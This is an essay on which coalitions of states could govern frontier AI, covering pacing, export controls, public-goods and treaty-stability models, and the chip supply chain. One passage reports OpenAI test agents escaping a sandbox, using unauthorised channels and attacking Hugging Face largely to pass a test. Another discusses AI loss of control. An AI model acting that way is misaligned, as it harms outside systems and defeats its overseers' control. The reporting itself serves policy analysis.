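# Which coalition of states would be enough to govern frontier AI development

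## Frontier AI, the states that matter to it, and the coalitions proposed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of training them. In December 2026 the term covers the largest models of a handful of companies, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These systems write software, carry out research tasks and operate computers for long stretches with little supervision. The companies that build them are based in very few countries, but their systems affect people in many others. Governments that want to control how the technology develops therefore have to ask how many states, and which ones, must act together to do so regardless of what the remaining states do.

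A frontier model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Training means feeding the network text, images or records of attempted tasks and adjusting the weights a little after each batch so that the output improves. The processing power this takes is called compute. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token (a word or a fragment of one). For a model with one trillion weights trained on twenty trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 9,500 years for this, and 50,000 such chips would need about ten weeks. These numbers are illustrative, but computation on this scale is why frontier training happens in very large data centres full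 of specialised chips. Developers then use more compute for further training, in which the model attempts tasks and the process reinforces whatever scored well, and for running the finished system. This dependence on hardware is convenient for governments, because data centres are harder to move than ideas and a few countries dominate the supply chain for the chips.

Training produces a file of weights. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which it can later withdraw. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Alternatively, the developer can publish the file, making the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Even a country that could never afford to train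 a frontier model can use an open-weight one.

Distillation is a halfway route, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic's position in the summer's argument over these practices was that governments should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, but that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

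The United States hosts most of the leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China has the strongest group outside the United States, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American, and France has Mistral, whose models trail the leaders. Other states matter because of what they supply or buy. Dutch and Japanese firms make machinery that advanced chip factories depend on, Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and few companies want to lose the European Union as a market. States that have significant capital, talent, markets or supply-chain positions, but are less powerful than the United States or China, are called middle powers.

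### What a government can do

The most familiar tools are licensing and testing rules. Licensing rules require developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model, and testing rules require them to look for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. Such powers can be narrow, as in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*. The framework behind the bill covers only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a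 biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. At the other extreme, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams (2026), in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

A government can also pace development, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made pacing one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), alongside a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. One version of the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

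Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or related services to named countries or buyers. According to CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, the United States has used them against China's AI industry since October 2022, with Dutch and Japanese cooperation. CeSIA adds that weapons and economic rivalry seem to have motivated the controls more than AI safety did. The controls are not a complete embargo, since Washington has licensed the sale of some Nvidia chips to China. Amodei has called for Congress to pass three bills that he believes would tighten the controls, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The bills, which were before Congress at the end of November, are the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

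The remaining tool is inspection. A rule about what happens inside a company does little if only the company can check whether it is followed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to unpublished information. A stronger version is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Between states, inspection is a form of verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested earlier in the decade that any compute cluster above a very high threshold should be subject to the equivalent of international weapons inspections.

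Licensing, testing, speed limits and inspection bind only developers within reach of a government's own courts, unless another government agrees to extend them. Export controls work by withholding inputs, so they can hurt a developer even in a country that has agreed to nothing. They fail to the extent that the country can smuggle those inputs, rent them abroad or learn to make them.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

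AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. They write software, analyse experiments and help develop the models that will replace them, though people still direct the work (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). The worry is that if each model speeds up the building of a better one, gains will compound faster than people can test or regulate the results. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer and that the loop was the main driver. He runs one of the companies concerned, so he is unusually well informed but also has a product to sell, and his statement is informed testimony rather than a measurement. If he is right, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would govern systems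 very unlike the ones its drafters had in mind.

In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using software tools.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, communicated through unauthorised channels and attacked outside systems, largely to find a way to pass the test. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its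 own agents four days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since extended to such tests would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, and that the protections around its public products can reduce this behaviour more than a hundredfold. But the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that required testing only before release would not have covered it. OpenAI also expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable, and some of those developers are in countries beyond the reach of American law.

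A week after OpenAI admitted its part, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatories on 29 July and later passed 1,300, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior staff at Google. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. It does not ask for a pause or even an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The letter is addressed only to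 the US government and does not specify which other governments should take part.

### The candidate coalitions

People have proposed five different groups of states to govern frontier AI. The groups differ in which states they leave out, and the case for each depends on what those states could do. An excluded state might train a comparable model itself, copy or steal one, or host companies that want to escape the rules.

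The United States could act alone, applying its own law to the companies within its borders and export controls to the rest of the world. This would leave out every other state, most importantly China. Few people openly propose this as a plan for governing AI, and President Donald Trump comes closest among those in office. He has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and is proud to lead in it, but also that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He is expressing a preference for national action more than claiming that it would be enough.

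In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their safety rules, share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other, and deny both to adversaries. It would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries willing to meet its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but the coalition is designed with China initially outside it.

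A coalition without the United States would consist of middle powers, probably with the European Union at its core. Its main instrument would be access to its markets. CeSIA describes how companies often apply EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the Brussels Effect, and Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied it to AI in 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung come closest to being named proponents of this coalition, although they describe influence over foreign companies, which is weaker than control. Most leading AI developers would be based outside the coalition.

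The United States and China together would cover nearly all the leading developers with only two signatures. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the official case for cooperation between them but warns that neither side should have illusions about their differences. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue, though that is far short of joint rules. A coalition of the two would leave out the middle powers, including those that supply both countries with chips or the machines to make them, and anyone able to build on published model weights.

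A worldwide agreement would leave out only the states that refused to join, and its difficulty would be dealing with those states and with members that cheated. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for an international standards body to set protocols for new models, and Altman and Elon Musk have endorsed the idea. Hassabis has also suggested that AI may one day need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

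## What it means for a coalition to be enough

Two people can disagree about whether a coalition needs China because they have different goals in mind, so judging the five coalitions requires a definition of "enough". A coalition of states is sufficient for a goal if its members can act together in a way that achieves the goal whatever other states do. A state is necessary for a goal if no coalition without it is sufficient. A sufficient coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it insufficient.

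One goal can have several minimal coalitions. Suppose states A and B could achieve a goal together, and so could A and C, but B and C could not, and no state could do it alone. The coalition of A and B is then minimal, and so is the coalition of A and C. A is necessary, but B and C are not. So showing that the United States and China would be enough together does not establish that China is necessary. To establish that, one would have to show that every coalition without China would fail.

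Sufficiency depends on what the members could do, so a coalition can be sufficient even if it never uses its power. The phrase "whatever the states outside choose" covers only what those states are able to do. A country with no chips cannot train a frontier model next month, though it might be able to in ten years. A claim that some coalition is enough therefore needs to include a goal, a period and a level of risk that people will tolerate, all of which are missing from "America can handle this alone".

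### Five goals

Common safety testing means developers put frontier models through an agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. After the Hugging Face attack, it might also have to cover models that developers use only internally. Pacing means the best systems anywhere improve no faster than an agreed rate, and a halt means nobody trains a system beyond an agreed level of capability. Keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists means no such group gets a system that could seriously help it with, say, a biological weapon. Preventing domination means no state gains so much power through AI that the others can no longer resist it.

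These goals can conflict. A group of states strong enough to impose a halt on all others might also be strong enough to dominate them, and the excluded states would have good reason to worry about that.

### Weakest links, best shots and sums

Much of the dispute over coalitions is about how the efforts of different states combine. Economists have studied this for public goods, which are goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Everyone benefits from a stable climate, for example, whether or not they help protect it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. A company or state bears the full burden of its precautions but shares the benefit with the whole world, so it will tend to take too few.

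Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in other ways. Let xᵢ be what state i contributes and X the amount everyone ends up with.

- For an aggregate good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- For a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ).
- For a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ).

If three states contribute 2, 5 and 9, everyone gets 16 under the aggregate rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the third state raises its contribution from 9 to 11, everyone still gets 2 under the weakest-link rule.

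*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) examines global public goods. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one country with a good enough rocket can save everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the virus can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. Limiting climate change is an aggregate good, because a tonne of emissions has the same effect wherever it comes from.

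The weakest-link case has one advantage, which is that states have less reason to free-ride. A state that shirks on an aggregate good still enjoys nearly all of it, whereas a state that shirks on a weakest-link good reduces everyone's benefit, including its own, to the level of its contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. This result is an unsafe guide to AI, because a state that breaks a halt may gain a decisive advantage over its rivals as well as saving itself effort, and players in the experiments faced no comparable threat from each other.

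The three rules also expose a gap in the common argument that global risks require global governance. A risk can threaten every country without every country being needed to prevent it, as the asteroid shows. Ryan (2026) makes the argument in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, writing that "Risks that are global in consequence require governance that is global in reach." *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly holds that no single country can address global challenges. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports two reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation. The first, that AI harms cross borders, has the same gap. The second is that checking compliance will probably take international cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. This reason is better because it identifies a task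 that a small group might be unable to do.

### Which rule fits which goal

Inventing good safety tests is a best-shot good, since one capable institute can publish a test that everyone else uses. One country may well pay for this alone. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett argues that a state will probably supply an all-or-nothing good by itself if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as he thinks it did for the United States with the polio vaccine. The analogy is imperfect because a state may not want to share safety research with its competitors, since some of it, Blomquist and colleagues warn, also makes AI systems more capable.

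Applying the tests is closer to an aggregate good. Every developer that tests its models removes some danger, even if others do not. A partial coalition therefore provides part of the benefit, and somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. The main threat is that developers will move to places with laxer rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight.

Pacing and a halt follow the weakest-link rule, because the frontier moves as fast as its fastest developer. If five developers slow down and a sixth at the same level does not, the sixth sets the pace. Pacing is less demanding than a halt, because an outsider well behind the leaders doesn't affect the frontier until it catches up, and catching up takes longer when the members are still moving. A halt must eventually bind everyone who could reach the forbidden level. It is an example of mutual restraint, Barrett's term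 for agreeing what states ought not to do, which has its own chapter in *Why Cooperate?*.

Keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals is also mostly a weakest-link problem, but more states can spoil it. A terrorist group needs only one source, such as a published model or weights stolen from a careless company. The frontier advances every year, but the capability a model needs to be useful to a bioterrorist stays roughly the same, so more and more developers can reach it. A coalition that controls every frontier developer could succeed at pacing and still fail here. But defences such as patched software and vaccine stockpiles are cumulative, so even a small coalition can reduce the damage.

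Preventing domination fits the scheme less well. A single rival strong enough to resist a would-be dominator protects everyone, including states that contributed nothing, which makes the goal look like a best-shot good. But the protector may then become the next threat, so a coalition's strength can count against it here, unlike with the other four goals. The alternative is for every state capable of dominating to accept limits on itself, which makes each of them necessary.

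### A hard case: losing control when only a few can build

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can no longer stop it. Blomquist and colleagues compare unsafe AI development to infectious disease, which can start in one place and spread everywhere. If that comparison holds, loss of control is a weakest-link problem and every country matters. But it may not be a weakest-link problem, because a virus can break out in any country, while perhaps only three or four actors in the world can build an AI system capable of escaping its developer.

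Preventing a loss of control over AI is a weakest-link problem, but only among the states where it is built. Under the weakest-link rule, as Hirshleifer (1985) restated it in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the level of a public good equals the smallest contribution by any member of the community. A review of *Why Cooperate?* observes that the world can limit climate change without help from Monaco or Montenegro, and the list of countries that cannot cause a loss of control is much longer. Blomquist and colleagues worry that talk of a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states, but it need not if those leaders are the only possible weak links.

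Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, under which only the least careful builder matters, is also too harsh. Suppose each of three builders has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control over some period, and careful practice would cut this to 1 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, if none of them is careful, about 12 per cent if two are, and about 3 per cent if all three are. Two careful builders therefore remove more than half the risk, although under a strict weakest-link rule they would achieve nothing. They cannot bring it below the third builder's 10 per cent. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's rule as the extreme case of a wider class of "weaker-link" goods, and loss of control seems to belong in that class. Whether two careful builders are enough then depends on how much risk is tolerable, since 12 per cent is within a limit of 15 per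 cent but above a limit of 5 per cent.

That calculation assumes the third builder carries on as before. If it sees an opportunity and cuts corners, doubling its risk to 20 per cent, the total rises back to about 22 per cent and the coalition has gained little.

A more hopeful reply is that a careful leader's AI systems might be able to contain a runaway system built elsewhere. Loss of control would then be a best-shot problem, which one state could solve. But nobody has built such systems yet, and this is a lot to expect of them.

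If OpenAI is right that other developers will soon catch up with its research model, the number of builders will rise above three or four. A small group of states might then be enough today but not in a few years, even if no member leaves.

### When a coalition holds together

Members do leave, though, and the standard explanation comes from the study of cartels. A cartel is a group of firms that restrict their output to raise the price. Firms outside it get the higher price without cutting their output, so they earn more than the members do, which gives members a reason to leave. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) showed that a cartel can hold together anyway, because a firm that leaves also lowers the price it will get outside.

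When a cartel has k members, each member earns a profit of M(k) and each outsider earns O(k). The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, or O(k − 1) ≤ M(k). It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining, or M(k + 1) ≤ O(k). D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that, for any finite number of identical firms, at least one cartel size meets both conditions. In their example, the only stable size is three whenever the industry has at least four firms. With ten firms, and profits scaled so that each firm earns 100 when there is no cartel, a cartel of three gives each member 102.3 and each outsider 104.7. A member that left would earn 102.0 and an outsider that joined would earn 104.2, so neither would gain by switching.

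Treaties resemble cartels in that no higher authority can make anyone join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, illustrates the problem with a simple example. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets 3z − 4, and each country that does not cooperate gets 3z. With five countries, full cooperation would give everyone 11, but a single country that left would get 12. The remaining four could threaten to stop cooperating in response, but nobody would believe them because they would be giving up 8 each to get nothing. The only stable outcome is for two countries to cooperate and get 2 each, while the other three get 6 each.

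With 150 countries and the same payoffs, full cooperation would be worth 446 to each country, but still only two would sign. If instead each cooperating country gives up 149 to provide 1 to every country, itself included, all 150 will sign and each will be better off by 1. Barrett finds more generally that nearly every country joins when there is little to gain and hardly any join when there is a lot, because it is hard to punish others by withholding cooperation that is worth a lot. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises the choice as one between broad but shallow agreements and deep but narrow ones. Barrett adds in a later paper that countries will often do better with the broad but shallow kind.

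It is unclear how much of this applies to AI, because Barrett assumes that all countries are alike and that they cannot exclude anyone from the benefits. The states that matter for frontier AI differ greatly, so some could pay others to join, and a coalition can reserve chips and market access for its members. The threat to retaliate is also believable, unlike in a climate treaty, because if one major power resumed training, the others would too. A halt among three or four states might be more stable than in Barrett's model, provided that each state prefers a halt to a race and would notice a breach.

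In Barrett's model, the worst a cheating member can do is what it would do if it left, so a treaty that deters countries from leaving also deters them from cheating. But Barrett assumes that every country can see what the others do. A state that trains a forbidden AI model in secret gets the benefits of leaving without triggering the punishment.

### A leader, a rival and a supplier

A toy example with three states shows how the minimal coalition changes with the goal. The leader has the best AI systems and serves 70 per cent of the world's users. The rival is a year behind and serves the other 30 per cent. The supplier trains no models, but it makes the only machines that can produce new AI chips, and neither of the others could build such machines within five years. If the supplier decided to train frontier models, it would need three years.

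Suppose the testing goal is for at least 90 per cent of AI use next year to run on models that have passed common tests. The leader and the rival can achieve this together by ordering their own developers to meet it. The leader cannot achieve it alone, because its developers' models account for only 70 per cent of use. The leader and the supplier cannot achieve it either, because the rival can keep serving its users with the chips it already has.

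Suppose a halt means that nobody trains a system better than the leader's current best for five years. If the rival already has enough chips to pass that level, all three actors are necessary, since any one of them could break the halt within the five years. If the rival has too few chips, the leader and the supplier are enough. The leader stops training and the supplier sells the rival no machines, so the rival can't pass that level.

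| Coalition | Testing | Halt, if the rival has enough chips | Halt, if the rival has too few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Leader and rival | Minimal | Not enough | Not enough |
| Leader and supplier | Not enough | Not enough | Minimal |
| Rival and supplier | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| All three | Enough, but not minimal | Minimal | Enough, but not minimal |

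When the rival has too few chips, a coalition needs it for testing but not for a halt. The coalition for a more drastic goal therefore need not be larger than the coalition for a less drastic one, or contain it.

The supplier might not stay in the coalition. *(Un)stable vertical collusive agreements* extends the 1983 definition of stability to groups that combine suppliers with firms further down the chain. As before, a member stays only if it would not gain by leaving, taking into account the effects of its own departure. Suppose the halt is worth 4 a year to the supplier and sales to the rival are worth 6, so the supplier will leave. If the leader pays it 3 a year to stay, it gets 7 inside the coalition and 6 outside, and the halt lasts as long as the leader keeps paying.

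### Five tests

Real coalitions also have to deal with secrecy and resentment, which the toy example leaves out. Five tests cover what a coalition needs in practice.

1. Reach over developers. The members must control, through their courts or through supplies, every developer that could spoil the goal. For pacing that means the few near the frontier. For keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists it means anyone able to publish a dangerous model.

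2. Willingness of members. Each member must prefer staying to leaving, and must be prepared to use the powers that the coalition relies on.

3. Time before an outsider catches up. This has to be longer than the goal takes to achieve. A year might be ample for agreeing on tests and useless for a halt that has to last ten.

4. Ability to verify. Members must be able to catch each other cheating, and if the plan depends on an outsider being behind, they must be able to tell how far behind it is. Ryan argues that this requires visibility where the risks actually are, which may not be where political trust exists.

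5. Acceptance by those left out. This may seem irrelevant, since a sufficient coalition succeeds whatever outsiders do. But outsiders who reject the rules have more reason to build their own chips or to welcome developers who want to escape. Ryan thinks states will not cooperate with rules they had no part in writing, and Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own growth. Coercion does not reliably solve the problem. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

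A coalition is not enough for a given goal if it fails on reach, willingness, time or verification. Poor acceptance is less immediately fatal, unless the goal is to prevent domination, but it shortens the time before outsiders catch up.

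## The chip supply chain and who can withhold what

In the toy example, one state made machines that nobody else could make. Several states in the real chip supply chain are in roughly that position. A chokepoint is a step that so few suppliers can perform that they can stop the rest of the chain by withholding it. A coalition that wants to govern AI through chips needs the states that control the chokepoints, or at least enough of them that an excluded country can't work around the coalition.

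### From a design to a finished chip

An AI chip starts as a design for connecting tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its arithmetic. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. All three companies are American. Huawei and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, so withholding American designs hurts China less than it would hurt a country with no chip designers.

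Advanced chips have too many transistors for engineers to lay out by hand, so they use design software. Three companies dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German parent. Customers usually need licence keys that expire. Under US rules from December 2024, a new key counts as a new export of the software, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The US government can therefore cut off a restricted customer that already has the software installed.

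A factory, or fab, then builds the transistors layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Export restrictions prevent ASML from selling them to China. Older machines can print fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra pass adds cost and ruins more chips. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee that without EUV machines China was struggling to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better at scale. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls, but ASML's monopoly is not in dispute.

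Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch them away and look for defects. Most of these machines come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese companies also make most of the light-sensitive coatings called photoresists. Each step usually has a few suppliers, and Chinese firms already make some of the less demanding tools.

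Making good chips with this equipment takes years of practice. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, mostly in Taiwan but now also in the United States. Samsung and Intel also have advanced fabs, but neither could quickly replace TSMC.

A packaging plant then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make this memory in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

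China controls a chokepoint in raw materials. Rare earths are 17 metals whose uses include the powerful magnets in precision motors. China mines more than half of the world's supply and refines about nine-tenths of it. Other countries have ore but few refineries. China also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips.

| Step | Main suppliers | How many | Rough time to replace them |
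|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Three companies for most AI compute | China already has substitutes, but weaker ones |
| Design software | United States, one with a German parent | Three companies | Several years |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | One company | About a decade |
| Other equipment and materials | United States, Japan | A handful for each tool | Three to ten years |
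| Fabrication | Taiwan | One company for almost all leading AI chips | Five years or more, even with the right machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Three companies | Three to five years |
| Refined rare earths | China | Many companies, nearly all in one country | Three to ten years |

The replacement times are rough judgements based on how long the current suppliers took to develop their technology and how long factories take to build. EUV lithography took more than two decades to develop before chipmakers used it for mass production in 2019. A country that knows a method works, hires people who have used it and doesn't mind losing money could be faster.

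### Where the compute is

About 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China (including chips made there), and the remaining 18 per cent to all other countries. These estimates are from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which draws on customs records. An older Epoch AI estimate, which counted large clusters of chips as of May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. The methods differ too much to show that China's share fell.

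Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is in other countries, so the US government has influence over data centres outside its territory.

China clearly has enough compute to train large models, even with only a tenth of the world's total. Stanford HAI puts that total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. A tenth of that is 1.7 million, or 34 times the number of chips in the illustrative training run described earlier. However, China's compute is spread over many companies, which also need it to serve their customers.

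Withholding chips mainly affects how fast a country falls behind. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China kept its existing chips but added none from today, while everyone else's compute kept growing at that pace, China's share would drop from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent in one year and 1 per cent in two.

### How far American law reaches

The United States claims authority over all American-made goods wherever they are, and over some goods that foreigners make abroad. According to Mondaq, a foreign product can fall under US export law in two ways. It can contain enough American content, normally at least 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if it is going to a sanctioned country. It can also be the "direct product" of certain American technology or equipment. A fab that uses American tools may therefore need US permission to sell certain chips, even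 if no American company takes part in the sale.

A foreign-built machine worth $100 million with $8 million of American parts would fall below both thresholds for American content. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap for some chipmaking equipment in its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Any American content now brings certain machines under US law if they are destined for advanced chip production. In principle, this could give Washington control over most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. But some of the new controls exempt companies based in allied countries, so the United States still relies on the allies' own laws in those cases.

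In October 2022, the United States first imposed broad controls on China's access to AI chips and the means of making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. American law dealt well with purchases because the best chips were American designs. It was weaker on manufacturing because a Chinese fab that could no longer buy some American machines could look for Dutch or Japanese ones. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) called the measures unilateral and predicted that their long-term effect would depend greatly on whether governments such as those of the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones.

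Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023. That October the United States added more types of equipment to its list, in what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch rules. So even the United States, which has the longest legal reach, needed two other governments to make its equipment controls work.

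### How well the controls held in late 2026

Washington itself relaxed the controls in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is from an older generation than Nvidia's best chips but still powerful. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalised the change in January. BIS would now judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and chips passing through the country on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

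China then bought very few H200s. By May the United States had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic chips and reportedly feared that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that a Commerce official had told Congress that "very few" had arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing later let in about 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent.

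By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly sales to China of chips from the H200's generation and said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said that China had largely refused delivery even before this, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). American policy had allowed these sales, and the main obstacle was Chinese policy. A coalition can't count on China to keep refusing the chips, because Beijing could change its mind.

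China has gained more computing power from smuggled chips than from licensed H200s. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. It made one estimate from evidence of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of their resale. The two ranges overlap substantially, which gives some support to the result, but they share some sources, and the top of the overall range is more than five times the bottom. If the median is right, China had about two million H100-equivalents in total, and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add about 30 per cent.

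Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being diverted to China on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. That gap is hard to explain by the ordinary discrepancies common in trade data. In November Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, the third he had authorised that year, according to Business Today. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export controls, reportedly opposed it.

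Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting American chips in other countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that they were using data centres in South-East Asia, among other places. BIS moved to stop this on 16 November with a rule meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

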